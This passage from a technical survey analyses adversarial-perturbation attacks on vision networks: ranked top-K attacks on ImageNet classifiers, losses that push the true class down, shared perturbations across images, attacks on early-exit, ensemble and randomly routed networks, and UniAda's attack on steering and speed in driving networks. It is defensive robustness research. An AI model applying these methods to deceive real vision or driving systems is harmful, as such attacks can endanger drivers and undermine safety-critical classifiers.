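| 10 | 9 × 100 | 11.8 | 7.82 | 51.2 | 6.14 |
| 10 | 9 × 1,000 | 64.5 | 5.99 | 98.4 | 3.45 |

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 3.45, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, changes each value by about 2.3/255.

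Distillation is clearly better on this network, but its advantage in success rate does not hold on every network. On a third architecture, AOGNet, both losses succeeded on more than 99.8% of images at K = 10 with 9 × 1,000 steps, although distillation again needed smaller changes. At K = 20 and above, both losses mostly failed even with that many steps.

### Why these losses break down on long lists

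The extended margin is zero only when the list is right, so its weakness must come from its gradient. While the true class is on top, each of the K terms compares it with the lowest-scoring target up to that point in the list. A target therefore gets weight only if its logit is lower than those of all earlier targets. With 20 random targets, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6, are pushed up at the first step. If the first target has the lowest logit of the 20, only that target is pushed up. As the targets overtake one another, the weight keeps jumping between them.

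The loss can also disrupt targets that are already in the right order, as an example from Paniagua and colleagues shows. The attacker wants classes 2, 3 and 1 in that order, and the network currently ranks the five classes 4, 2, 3, 5, 1. Each term of the loss compares class 4 with one target, so the gradient lowers the logit of class 4 and raises the logits of the three targets equally. If the attacker could edit the logits directly, the targets would keep their order. But a change to the pixels may raise class 1 much faster than class 2, and the next ranking could be 1, 3, 2, 4, 5. Nothing in the gradient prevents this until the order has already broken.

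Distillation has the opposite problem, because its loss can be lower for a failed attack than for a successful one. Suppose K = 20 and the network matches P exactly, except that the first two targets have swapped places. The attack has failed, but the KL divergence is only 0.02. If the network instead ranks all 20 targets correctly but gives each a probability of about 5%, the attack has succeeded and the divergence is about 1.2. The loss penalizes deviations from the particular gaps between targets in P, even though any gaps that preserve the order would be enough.

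The divergence also barely depends on the order of the lower-ranked targets. The 20th target has a probability of 0.09% in P, and swapping the last two targets adds 221 times less to the divergence than swapping the first two, though either swap makes the attack fail. The problem gets worse with every extra target. Past K = 31, the last target's logit drops below 1 and may no longer exceed the logits of classes that aren't targets.

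### QuadAttacK

QuadAttacK finds the nearest features that satisfy the inequalities, instead of using a hand-built loss on the logits. The features are a list of numbers u, from which the final linear layer in most classifiers computes the logits as z = Au + b. Because the inequalities are linear in the logits, they are also linear in the features. Finding the nearest features that satisfy them is therefore a quadratic programme, a kind of problem that standard solvers can solve exactly.

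1. Run the image through the network to get its features u.
2. Find the features û that are closest to u and give the desired ranking, with a lead of at least 0.2 in each inequality.
3. Backpropagate the distance between u and û, together with a penalty on the size of the change, and take one step in the image.

This looks very different from choosing one weight per class, but it amounts to the same thing. The theory of Lagrange multipliers says that at the solution

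û − u = Σ_i w_i · a_i

where a_i is row i of A and the weights w_i add up to zero. Row a_i is also the gradient of logit i with respect to the features. After backpropagation, the distance term therefore moves the image along Σ_i w_i · ∇ₓz_i, the same form as for every loss on the logits. The solver chooses all the weights together, taking into account which logits tend to rise and fall with one another. An inequality that already holds with room to spare gets no weight unless the other changes would break it.

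Suppose the features of the cat photograph are its five logits. The closest logits that rank truck first and speed sign second are 2.5 for truck, 2.3 for speed sign, 2.1 for both Persian cat and Siamese cat, and 2.0 for tabby cat. The table compares the resulting weights with those of the two hand-built losses.

| Class | Logit | Extended margin | Distillation | Quadratic programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
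| Persian cat (true) | 4.0 | −2 | −0.488 | −1.9 |
| Siamese cat | 3.5 | 0 | −0.130 | −1.4 |
| Tabby cat | 2.0 | 0 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Truck | 1.0 | 1 | 0.331 | 1.5 |
| Speed sign | 0.5 | 1 | 0.204 | 1.8 |

The extended margin loss does not act on the score for "Siamese cat", which will prevent the attack from succeeding once the score for "Persian cat" has fallen. The distillation loss pushes up the score for "truck" more strongly than the score for "speed sign", even though "speed sign" needs the larger increase, because the loss's weights are proportional to the current probabilities.

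Paniagua and colleagues tested the three methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with five random target lists each. The networks were two convolutional ones, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and two transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-S. At K = 1, with 30 steps, all three methods succeeded on about 99% of images or more on the first three networks. At K = 5, with 9 × 30 steps on ResNet-50, the extended margin succeeded on 42.2%, distillation on 95.0% and QuadAttacK on 99.5%, with average ℓ2 lengths of 3.35, 1.93 and 1.61. These are the success rates in percent for longer lists, with a single run of 60 steps:

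| Network | Margin, K = 10 | Distillation, K = 10 | QuadAttacK, K = 10 | QuadAttacK, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 10.0 | 99.8 | 25.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.9 | 51.1 | 99.6 | 91.8 |
| ViT-B | 0 | 0 | 84.8 | 59.6 |
| DeiT-S | 0 | 5.3 | 97.8 | 75.0 |

At K = 20, the other two methods never succeeded. QuadAttacK's average ℓ2 length on ResNet-50 was 5.06 at K = 10 and 7.74 at K = 20.

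Solving the programme slows QuadAttacK to about 2.5 steps per second on ResNet-50, compared with 32 for distillation. The extra computation doesn't explain the gap in success, though. Nine 60-step distillation runs take less time than one 60-step run of QuadAttacK, and at K = 10 they succeeded on only 20.2% of the images.

### RisingAttacK

The smallest change in the features doesn't necessarily correspond to the smallest change in the image, because the layers before the last are far from linear. RisingAttacK, introduced in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025), therefore solves the programme in image space instead of feature space.

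At each step, it approximates the whole network by a linear function around the current image. This requires the Jacobian, a matrix whose rows are the gradients of the logits with respect to the pixels. The inequalities are then linear in the pixels, but a programme with 150,528 pixel values and 999 inequalities would be too slow to solve repeatedly. The attack shrinks it in two ways:

- It keeps only the K targets, 5K other logits and one smooth term in place of the maximum over the classes off the list.
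- It computes a singular value decomposition of the matrix of inequalities. This gives a small set of perpendicular directions in the image, the right singular vectors. To a first approximation, a change perpendicular to all of them has no effect on the inequalities, so the smallest useful change must be a combination of them.

The solver then has to find one coefficient per direction, or about six per target. A large singular value marks a direction in which a small change to the pixels moves the ranking a lot.

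The singular vectors span the same space as the differences between the logit gradients, so the solution is again a weighted sum of logit gradients. The new part of RisingAttacK is therefore how it chooses the weights.

The published derivation mistakenly multiplies both sides of a set of inequalities by a rotation matrix. This is valid for equations, but it can subtract one inequality from another, and a ≤ 0 and b ≤ 0 don't imply a − b ≤ 0. Leaving the matrix on the left-hand side would fix the problem without making the programme larger. The measured success rates don't depend on the derivation, since they come from the network's actual rankings.

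The attack switches between two versions of the programme. If it has gone too long without reaching the desired ranking, it looks for the valid image closest to the current one, to reach that ranking quickly. Otherwise it looks for the valid image closest to the original, to keep the change small. It also caps the largest 0.5% of pixel changes.

The next table gives success rates in percent after 60 steps, with average ℓ2 lengths in brackets:

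| Network | Attack | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | QuadAttacK | 100.0 (1.44) | 99.7 (4.00) | 98.7 (6.52) | 83.4 (10.09) |
| | RisingAttacK | 99.9 (0.61) | 95.6 (1.15) | 99.4 (2.08) | 83.1 (3.75) |
| DenseNet-121 | QuadAttacK | 100.0 (1.52) | 100.0 (3.97) | 99.9 (6.76) | 83.4 (11.63) |
| | RisingAttacK | 100.0 (0.70) | 99.9 (1.22) | 100.0 (2.69) | 98.1 (5.99) |
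| ViT-B | QuadAttacK | 100.0 (1.57) | 99.8 (3.64) | 91.3 (4.52) | 78.3 (7.91) |
| | RisingAttacK | 93.9 (0.44) | 57.1 (1.17) | 99.4 (1.99) | 98.6 (3.76) |
| DeiT-B | QuadAttacK | 100.0 (1.39) | 99.8 (3.40) | 97.6 (4.37) | 96.1 (7.70) |
| | RisingAttacK | 97.9 (0.33) | 99.9 (1.06) | 100.0 (1.51) | 99.6 (2.92) |

QuadAttacK does much better on ResNet-50 at K = 20 than it did in the 2023 results, probably because the two papers used different pretrained versions of the network. At K = 30, RisingAttacK still succeeds on 41% to 95% of images, while QuadAttacK succeeds on at most 33%.

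RisingAttacK's changes are a quarter to half the size of QuadAttacK's. Some of that advantage may come from tuning. In the 2023 tests on ResNet-50 at K = 10, trying nine values of the trade-off constant rather than one reduced the ℓ2 length of QuadAttacK's changes from 5.06 to 1.94, but took nine times as much computation.

Paniagua and colleagues write that RisingAttacK consistently outperforms QuadAttacK, but they base this on a score that multiplies the ratio of success rates by the average ratio of the sizes of the changes. On ViT-B at K = 5, RisingAttacK fails on 43% of images and QuadAttacK on 0.2%, yet the score is 1.76 to 1 in RisingAttacK's favour because its successful changes are so small. RisingAttacK doesn't fail because the task is too hard, since it succeeds on 99.4% of images at K = 10, and any attack that fixes the first ten places also fixes the first five. It does slightly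 better at K = 5 with 30 steps than with 60, so the cause may be the way the attack goes back to shrinking the change.

Comparing the attacks at equal numbers of steps also ignores that each step of RisingAttacK takes longer. On all four networks at K = 20, RisingAttacK with 30 steps takes more time and succeeds less often than QuadAttacK with 60. On ViT-B, for example, RisingAttacK takes 8.0 seconds per image and has a success rate of 49.6%, while QuadAttacK takes 5.0 seconds and has a success rate of 78.3%. RisingAttacK spends most of its time computing the Jacobian, which Paniagua and colleagues expect to speed up.

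NC State's press release *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want* says RisingAttacK can manipulate "all of the most widely used AI computer vision systems". The tests cover four ImageNet classifiers and give the attack full access to their parameters.

### Pushing the true class down

An attacker may not care which classes come first as long as the true one is far down the list. Ordered attacks are a poor fit for this goal, because they allow the true class to sit in place K + 1. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, measure success by the rank of the true class after the attack, which on ImageNet runs from 1 to 1,000. Their loss, normalised cross-entropy, subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes from that of the true class:

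L = CE_y − (1/C) Σ_k CE_k

The logarithm of the softmax denominator is the same in every CE_k, so it cancels, leaving

L = (1/C) Σ_k z_k − z_y

The loss is the average logit minus the true class's logit. Its weights are 1/C − 1 for the true class and 1/C for every other class, whatever the logits are, so they can't underflow. On the cat photograph, L is 2.2 − 4.0 = −1.8, and the weights are −0.8 for Persian cat and 0.2 for each of the others. Dividing the logits by 100 gave ordinary cross-entropy almost the same weights. Equal weights were a weakness in that case because the attacker needed only one class to overtake the true one, but they are useful here because every class that overtakes Persian cat lowers its rank by one.

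Zhang and colleagues justify the loss geometrically, observing that a trained network's logits nearly always add up to about zero. With three classes, the logits then lie on a plane, where the directions that favour each class are 120° apart. The direction straight away from class A lowers A's logit and raises those of B and C equally, and normalised cross-entropy follows this direction. For an image of class A with logits of 1, 0.2 and −1.2 for A, B and C, cross-entropy points about 19° away from that direction towards B, the runner-up, and the margin points 30° away from it. Both get the image across the boundary with B sooner, but move it away from A more slowly. With 1,000 classes, the margin's angle is about 45°.

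The argument assumes the attacker can move the logits freely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't realistic, but their results agree with the argument. They attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps, and tested the altered images on other networks. The table gives the average rank of the true class, with the ordinary success rate in brackets.

| Loss | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 |
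|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 390 (100%) | 15 (76.5%) | 19 (74.3%) | 24 (85.6%) | 5 (34.6%) |
| Cross-entropy | 753 (100%) | 34 (75.4%) | 41 (76.4%) | 61 (85.2%) | 8 (34.8%) |
| Normalised cross-entropy | 1,000 (100%) | 72 (75.8%) | 81 (78.5%) | 145 (85.6%) | 13 (36.8%) |

On ResNet-50, normalised cross-entropy ranks the true class last on essentially every image. On the other networks, it pushes the true class two to six times as far down the ranking as the margin loss does, although the two losses' ordinary success rates differ by at most 4.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strength measured by rank carries over to other networks, contrary to a common belief that stronger attacks transfer worse.

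The drawback is that this loss makes slower progress in the first steps, because it pushes up the score for truck as hard as the score for Siamese cat. That did no harm when the network was undefended and the attacker had a large budget, but it could matter on a robust network, where the attacker may only just be able to make one rival class score highest.

### One perturbation for many images and labels

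The attacker can also fix one prediction on each of many images with a single change. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, adds the same perturbation P to n images and chooses a separate target class t_i for each. The loss is the average of the targeted cross-entropies:

L = (1/n) Σ_i log p_{t_i}(X_i + P)

Fort maximised it with the Adam optimiser on a standard ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 × 224 and random ImageNet classes as targets. After 200 steps, a single perturbation sent every image to its own target in batches of up to about 160. In larger batches, the perturbation controlled more images but no longer all of them, partly because cross-entropy keeps rewarding changes to images that have already reached their targets, as in the CD-UAP tests. Fort did not try a capped margin.

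The perturbations were larger than the usual 8/255. At higher resolution, the attack could control more images with smaller changes to each pixel. Images of random noise were about as easy to control as real ones.

From these results, Fort estimates how many separate regions of confident prediction surround an image. Suppose there are N regions within reach, and a random perturbation moves each image into a region of a random class. With C classes, the chance that all n images land on their targets is 1/Cⁿ, so N must be at least about Cⁿ for one such perturbation to exist. For 1,000 classes, that is 10³⁰⁰ with 100 images and 10⁴⁸⁰ with 160. Fort writes the estimate as 10^O(100) and argues that no defence could train on so many regions one by one.

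However, Cⁿ counts the combinations of labels that one perturbation can produce across n images, which can be far larger than the number of regions around any one image. Suppose each of 160 images has only two regions, separated by a flat boundary, and the boundaries face in independent directions. For any choice of sides, a single large enough perturbation can then move every image to its chosen side. That gives 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸. The experiment shows that an attacker has a lot of freedom in a space of 150,528 pixel values, but it doesn't show that each image has 10³⁰⁰ regions around it.

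Fort also controlled several predictions around a single image, using one perturbation that gave an aeroplane picture five different chosen classes when added once, twice and so on up to five times. The number of images that one perturbation could control fell as Fort averaged the logits of more separately trained networks, up to the ten tested.

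## Networks with several output branches

Some networks give several outputs for the same input. Each output comes from its own final layer, called an output branch, and the branches usually share some of the layers before it. Branches come from several kinds of design:

- Early exits are small classifiers attached to hidden layers, which let a network answer easy images early and save computation.
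- Task heads give different kinds of answer, such as a steering angle and an acceleration from the same camera image.
- Ensemble members are separately trained networks whose outputs the system combines.
- Parallel branches are alternative routes through a network, only one of which handles a given input.

Write z_i^b for the logit of class i in branch b, and M_b for the margin in that branch. The chain rule from the first section now has a double sum:

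∇ₓL = Σ_b Σ_i (∂L/∂z_i^b) · ∇ₓz_i^b

The loss still sets one weight per class, but now in every branch. The attacker must therefore also decide how to divide the effort among the branches.

### The loss depends on what counts as success

The right division follows from how the system turns its branches into an answer.

| The attacker needs | Matching loss |
|---|---|
| every branch wrong | min_b M_b, the smallest branch margin |
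| the averaged output wrong | the margin of the averaged logits |
| one known branch wrong | M_b for that branch |
| any branch wrong | max_b M_b, the largest branch margin |

Each of these losses is positive exactly when the attacker has succeeded. The last case arises when a system picks a branch at random and the attacker can keep trying.

Success on one of these goals doesn't guarantee success on another. Suppose the true class is Persian cat, and one branch gives Persian, Siamese and tabby cat logits of 2, 3 and 0, while another gives them 2, 0 and 3. Both branches are wrong by a margin of 1, but the averaged logits are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so the averaged output is right. The averaged output can also be wrong when one branch is right, if another branch is wrong by a large enough margin.

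### When averaging the losses fails

The simplest way to attack several branches is to average their losses. To see how this can fail, take two branches with two classes each, and let the attacker change two pixels by u and v, each between −1 and 1. The margins are

M_1 = −0.5 + 3u + v

M_2 = −0.5 − 2u + v

Raising v helps the attacker in both branches. Raising u helps in branch 1 and hurts in branch 2.

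| Change (u, v) | M_1 | M_2 | Average margin | Average cross-entropy | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.47 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 1.87 | −1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 |

The change (0, 1) makes both branches wrong. Both averages are higher at (1, 1), where branch 1 is very wrong and branch 2 is more firmly right than at the start. PGD from the original image goes straight to (1, 1) under either average, because u and v both rise at every step. This would be the better result against a system that averages its logits, but the attack fails if both branches must be wrong.

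Cross-entropy makes the problem worse. With two classes, it weights each branch's margin gradient by the probability of the wrong class, so the more wrong a branch already is, the more weight it gets. At (1, 1), branch 1 gets 84% of the weight.

PGD on the smallest margin, by contrast, raises u when branch 1 has the smaller margin and lowers u when branch 2 does, and it raises v at every step. After six steps of 0.1 it reaches (0, 0.6), where both branches are wrong by 0.1.

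The smallest margin switches abruptly from one branch to another, just as the ordinary margin switches between classes. A smooth version is

−μ · log Σ_b exp(−M_b/μ)

which is the smoothing that MOS-Attack uses for several losses on one output. With μ = 1, it puts over 99% of the weight at (1, 1) on branch 2. Another option is the sum of min(M_b, 0), which ignores a branch once it is wrong. This sum also reaches (0, 0.6) in six steps. It suits an attacker who can't fool every branch and wants to fool as many as possible, although it measures how far the remaining branches are from an error and doesn't count them.

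### Single, average and max-average attacks

In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) made one of the first systematic studies of attacks on early-exit networks. They added side branches to standard networks and let each image leave at the first branch that was confident enough. They measured confidence by the entropy of the branch's probabilities, −Σ_i p_i log p_i, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The network's prediction comes only from the branch where the image leaves, so the attacker needs that branch to be wrong.

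They defined three attacks, where CE_b is the cross-entropy in branch b and B is the number of branches:

- The single attack maximises CE_b for one chosen branch.
- The average attack maximises (1/B) Σ_b CE_b.
- The max-average attack runs the single attack on every branch in turn, then keeps the altered image with the highest value of (1/B) Σ_b CE_b.

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a ResNet-38 with six side branches on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. The three columns are versions of the network adversarially trained with different attacks.

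| Attack | Trained on final-branch attacks | Trained on average attacks | Trained on max-average attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, branch 1 | 12.02 | 71.56 | 69.71 |
| Single, branch 2 | 5.58 | 66.67 | 63.11 |
| Single, branch 6 | 41.68 | 45.83 | 44.12 |
| Single, final branch | 42.74 | 47.52 | 49.82 |
| Average | 9.14 | 42.09 | 43.32 |
| Average with random weights | 10.33 | 43.11 | 44.86 |
| Max-average | 7.15 | 40.53 | 43.43 |

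An attack on branch 2 reduces the accuracy of the network in the first column to 5.58%, because training left the early branches undefended and many altered images exit through them. An attack on only the final branch makes the network look robust. When training covers every branch, the same attack on branch 2 is among the weakest, and the attacks that use all the branches are the strongest.

None of these losses includes the exit rule. To fool the network at branch 1, the attacker has to make that branch both wrong and confident, or the image will continue to the next branch. The entropy threshold at the first branch of this ResNet-38 is 0.32. If only two classes have non-negligible probability, the wrong one needs about 90% of it, which is a margin of about 2.2 in logits. An attacker could therefore use the margin loss with κ set to at least 2.2, instead of requiring only a misclassification.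 Cross-entropy already encourages this confidence to some extent.

The max-average attack makes a separate altered image for each branch and keeps the one with the highest average loss across all branches, so it can pass over an image that would have fooled the network. If it kept an image that fooled the network whenever there was one, it would never do worse than the best single-branch attack. In five of the nine combinations of network and adversarial training that Hu and colleagues tested, it was weaker than the best single-branch attack. On a MobileNetV2 trained on max-average attacks, it left 50.18% accuracy, while always attacking the final branch left 46.99%.

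The robustness figures in the study are probably too high for a similar reason. Hu and colleagues take the lowest accuracy under any one attack as the worst case. Counting an image as wrong if any attack fools it, as AutoAttack does, could only lower that figure. Their best ResNet-38 has a worst case of 43.32%, about one point above the 42.29% of an ordinary ResNet-38 under PGD, so a stricter count could easily erase the lead.

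### Adapting the margin loss and AutoAttack

The exits of a network share many layers, so an attack on one exit partly carries over to the others. *NEO-KD* (2023), which introduces a training method meant to reduce this, measured how far it goes in a CIFAR-100 network with seven exits and ordinary adversarial training. The test used only images that every exit classified correctly. These are some of the success rates after 50 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy of one exit, in percent:

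| Attacked exit | Success at exit 1 | Success at exit 4 | Success at exit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 81.6 | 17.8 | 12.9 |
| Exit 4 | 27.3 | 73.3 | 23.4 |
| Exit 7 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 80.0 |

An attack on exit 4 transfers best to the other exits, but it succeeds at exit 7 on 23.4% of the images, so it fools all seven exits on at most that share. Training with *NEO-KD* lowers the average success rate at exits other than the attacked one from 23.7% to 20.1%.

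The main robustness measure in this work is average accuracy over all exits, and the average attack lowers it more than the max-average attack does. On a CIFAR-10 network with three exits and ordinary adversarial training, average accuracy is 40.04% under the average attack and 45.91% under the max-average attack. The average attack can search for a change that works on several exits together, while the max-average attack can only choose among changes that each target a single exit.

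Averaging the loss over the exits still doesn't treat them equally. *NEO-KD* reports that attacks on later exits tend to produce a higher total loss. The average and max-average attacks therefore concentrate on those exits, which sometimes end up less accurate than the earlier ones.

The same work also adapts the margin loss and AutoAttack to multi-exit networks. The margin attack maximises the average of M_b over the exits. For AutoAttack, both versions of Auto-PGD and Square Attack use the average loss over the exits, and FAB uses the average gradient. All of them count an image as adversarial only if every exit is wrong. These are the resulting accuracies on CIFAR-100, in percent, averaged over seven exits:

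| Attack | Ordinary adversarial training | NEO-KD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on average cross-entropy, 100 steps | 18.05 | 22.82 |
| Average margin | 36.49 | 39.35 |
| Adapted AutoAttack | 37.98 | 39.35 |

AutoAttack includes a version of PGD that uses the same average cross-entropy, yet accuracy under AutoAttack is 17 to 20 points higher than under plain PGD. *NEO-KD* acknowledges that the adapted attacks are relatively weak and attributes this to their origin in single-exit networks.

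A more specific explanation is that the attack uses three different criteria. It maximises an average loss and accepts an image only if all seven exits are wrong, but accuracy is then measured at each exit separately. If an altered image causes errors at only six exits and the attack returns the original image, as some implementations of AutoAttack do after a failure, those six errors are not counted. The accuracies fit this explanation. Under the adapted AutoAttack they rise from about 32% at the first NEO-KD exit to 43% at the last, much as accuracy on unaltered images usually does, while under PGD they stay between 20% and 25%.

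Two details of the comparison are also doubtful. The NEO-KD figures for the margin attack and AutoAttack are identical at all seven exits, which suggests a copying error. The appendix describes networks trained on average attacks, but the PGD figures match those for networks trained on max-average attacks. This mismatch can't explain the gap, because the NEO-KD network trained on average attacks was even less accurate under PGD, at 15.63%.

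### Weighing the members of an ensemble

An ensemble usually combines its members' outputs into one answer, so the attacker doesn't need to fool every member. If the system averages the logits, using the margin of the averaged logits as the loss puts the same weights on the class logits of every member. If the members vote between two classes, the attacker needs a majority of the votes, and the matching loss for an odd number of members is the median of their margins.

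Many ensembles average the probabilities. Write p_y^b for the true class's probability in member b. The cross-entropy of the averaged output is −log of the mean of p_y^b, and its gradient is

Σ_b ( p_y^b / Σ_c p_y^c ) · ∇ₓCE_b

This gradient is a weighted sum of the members' cross-entropy gradients, in which members that assign a higher probability to the true class get larger weights. Averaging the losses of the B members instead gives each gradient a weight of 1/B.

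The difference can be large. Take three members and two classes, with true-class probabilities of 0.999, 0.60 and 0.05. The average is 0.55, so the ensemble is right. Each member's share of the total weight on the margin gradients is as follows:

| True-class probability | Average of the members' losses | Loss of the averaged output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 0.60 | 30% | 83% |
| 0.05 | 70% | 16% |

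Averaging the losses directs most of the attack at the member that is already wrong, which can lower the ensemble's average by at most another 0.017, too little to change the answer. The loss of the averaged output acts mainly on the undecided member, where a fall from 0.60 to 0.44 is enough. Neither loss has much effect on the confident member, whose gradient is nearly zero. If the undecided member is hard to fool, the attacker may need to rescale the confident member's logits or give that member more weight. MORA, an attack designed for ensembles, is based on reweighting the members.

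Ensembles are also a common defence in security software. *CARE* (2024), a framework for testing these defences, finds that an adaptive attack easily defeats a simple ensemble. Its own defence also adjusts the members' weights, using Bayesian optimisation to find the most robust combination.

### Random routing

A defender can also hide which branch will produce the output. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Zhang, Bu and colleagues (2022) send each input through a shared first layer and then through one of four complete networks, chosen at random. Their training method, BORT, encourages the branches to compute different features, so that an input change that fools one branch is less likely to fool another.

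BORT's largest version has 67.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which Zhang, Bu and colleagues present as about seven points above the best earlier method without extra training data. But their own tests with PGD give much lower figures:

| Branches in the smaller version | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 55.9 | 59.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 65.8 |

With one branch, AutoAttack is slightly stronger than PGD, as expected. With random routing between several branches, it is weaker than PGD, and the gap grows with the number of branches. Auto-PGD sets its step size from loss values, which come from different branches under random routing. An attack may also stop once one branch misclassifies the image, even if another branch then classifies it correctly in the final test.

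Zhang, Bu and colleagues argue that random routing completely defeats gradient-based attacks because the attacker can't differentiate the choice of branch. They concede that a differentiable choice would leave the network very vulnerable. But a white-box attacker doesn't need to differentiate the choice, because they can run the image through all four branches and combine the losses. Averaging gradients over repeated runs, as Croce and Hein did against other randomised defences, has nearly the same effect.

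Results for separate branches suggest what such an attack could achieve. When PGD attacks one known branch, that branch keeps between 47.5% and 53.5% accuracy, and the other three keep between 62% and 68%. Averaged over the four equally likely routes, accuracy is between 60.5% and 62.8%. Attacking a single branch is therefore already stronger than AutoAttack, which left 65.8% accuracy.

An attack on all four branches together should be more effective still. If it fooled every branch as often as the four separate attacks do, accuracy would be 51.3%, about the same as for the one-branch version. If the branches resist a common change, accuracy would stay closer to the 59.3% that PGD reached under random routing. The extra branches would then add between zero and about eight points of accuracy, compared with the 14 implied by the AutoAttack results. Zhang, Bu and colleagues report no attack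 with a loss that uses every branch at each step.

An attacker who can submit an image repeatedly has an easier task, because only one branch has to be wrong. In this setting, attacking only the weakest branch reduces accuracy to 47.5% or less.

### Steering and speed

A driving network outputs numbers, so an attack on it can't aim to change a predicted class. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) attacks networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle and an acceleration. The attacker chooses a direction for each output, such as steering further right and accelerating more, and tries to move both outputs as far as possible in those directions.

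Let Δ_i be the change in output i, and let d_i be 1 or −1 depending on the chosen direction. In the attacker's sign, the loss for one image is

L = −Σ_i a_i · (1/β) · exp(−d_i Δ_i / β)

where a_i is the weight of output i and β is 2. UniAda adds this up over all the frames of a video and looks for one small change that works on every frame.

With equal weights, the loss for one frame is a form of the smooth smallest margin, because the attacker maximises −Σ_i exp(−d_i Δ_i/β) and taking the logarithm of the sum doesn't change the direction of the gradient. An output's weight in the gradient rises if it moves the wrong way and falls as it moves further in the right direction. This effect is weak in practice because β is large compared with the outputs. A steering change of 29° (0.51 radians) reduces the weight of steering by only 22%.

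UniAda therefore adjusts a_i during the attack, using a method from multi-task training:

1. For each output, compute the size of its weighted gradient, averaged over a small batch of frames.
2. Divide the output's current loss (in the form that the attack minimises) by its initial loss. A high ratio means slow progress.
3. Divide that ratio by the average ratio over the outputs and raise the result to the power of 10.
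4. Multiply this by the average gradient size to get a target size for the output's gradient, and move a_i so that the actual size approaches the target.
5. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.

The high power compensates for the flat loss. Suppose the steering loss has fallen to 95% of its initial value and the acceleration loss to 85%. The average is 90%, so the target gradient size for steering is (0.95/0.90)¹⁰, or 1.72, times the average, and the target for acceleration is 0.56 times the average. More weight therefore moves to steering. In a simulated drive behind a black car, acceleration changed quickly at first while steering barely moved. The attack then shifted weight to steering, which began to change while acceleration levelled off.

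Zhang, Keung and colleagues tested three driving networks on recorded videos, with perturbation budgets of 2/255 for simulated scenes and 5/255 for real ones. The table shows the average change in the chosen direction. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, used here with equal weights.

| Network | Output | FGSM | Equal weights | UniAda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS, simulated | Steering | 1.0° | 22.2° | 29.2° |
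| | Speed | 10.8 km/h | 21.9 km/h | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR, simulated | Steering | 0.7° | 22.6° | 25.6° |
| | Speed | 7.4 km/h | 17.4 km/h | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer, real | Steering | 1.1° | 3.1° | 3.5° |
| | Speed | −0.4 km/h | 1.1 km/h | 11.0 km/h |

Balancing matters most on MotionTransformer. With equal weights, the attack slowed the car in three of the seven real videos, although it was meant to speed it up. The failure on speed did not come with a larger steering error. In one of the three videos, equal weights changed steering by 1.94° and speed by −2.35 km/h, while UniAda changed them by 1.97° and 12.2 km/h.

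Attacks on steering alone also pushed in the wrong direction, DeepManeuver in four of the seven real videos and DeepBillboard in three. Zhang, Keung and colleagues suggest that DeepBillboard fails because it uses the absolute size of the steering error, so an error to the left counts as much as an equal error to the right. UniAda keeps the sign in its loss, and it moved both outputs in the intended direction in every video.

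UniAda beat versions of itself that attacked only one output. On CILRS, it changed steering by 29.2°, compared with 23.7° for the steering-only version. Zhang, Keung and colleagues conclude that the two goals help each other. Adding the second goal may help the search, but the steering-only attack must have stopped short of its maximum, because the best possible attack on steering alone would change steering at least as much as any attack with a second goal.

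The published success rates cover steering and speed separately, so they don't show how often both go wrong together. On MotionTransformer, UniAda changed steering by more than 3.5° in 33.5% of frames and speed by more than 4.6 km/h in 83.7%, so both happened together in between 17.2% and 33.5% of frames. Dividing each change by its threshold and recording the smaller result would measure the joint goal directly. The tests also used recorded video, so they don't show where a car would have gone after the first steering error.

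### Branches that the attacker adds

A white-box attacker can attach new branches to the hidden layers of a network with a single output. Yu, Gao and Xu do this in three stages in *LAFEAT*.

1. Freeze the network and train a small classifier on the output of each hidden block, using the ordinary training images. Each classifier averages the block's features over the image and applies one linear layer.
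2. Choose the hidden block that helps most in a trial attack. This is usually the last block but one.
3. Run PGD on a mixture of the hidden classifier's logits and the network's own.

The hidden classifier is used only to improve the direction of each attack step. It does not affect the network's prediction, and the attack still succeeds only if the final output is wrong.

With z for the final logits and h for the hidden classifier's, the attack maximises

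L = CE( β · z/Δ + (1 − β) · h/Δ_h , y )

where Δ and Δ_h are the true class's leads over the strongest wrong class in the two branches, and β sets the balance between them. Dividing by the leads puts both branches on the same scale. With β = 1, the loss is MIFPE with T = 1, provided the attacker treats Δ as a constant.

Suppose the hidden classifier gives the cat photograph logits of 1.2 for Persian cat, 0.2 for Siamese cat, 0.9 for tabby cat and 0 for the other two classes. Its runner-up is tabby cat, which trails by 0.3, while the final output's runner-up is Siamese cat. With β = 0.5, the mixed logits are 6.0, 3.8, 3.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Tabby cat now gets 40% of the positive weight, compared with 5% under MIFPE alone, so the attack pushes the image towards both Siamese cat and tabby cat.

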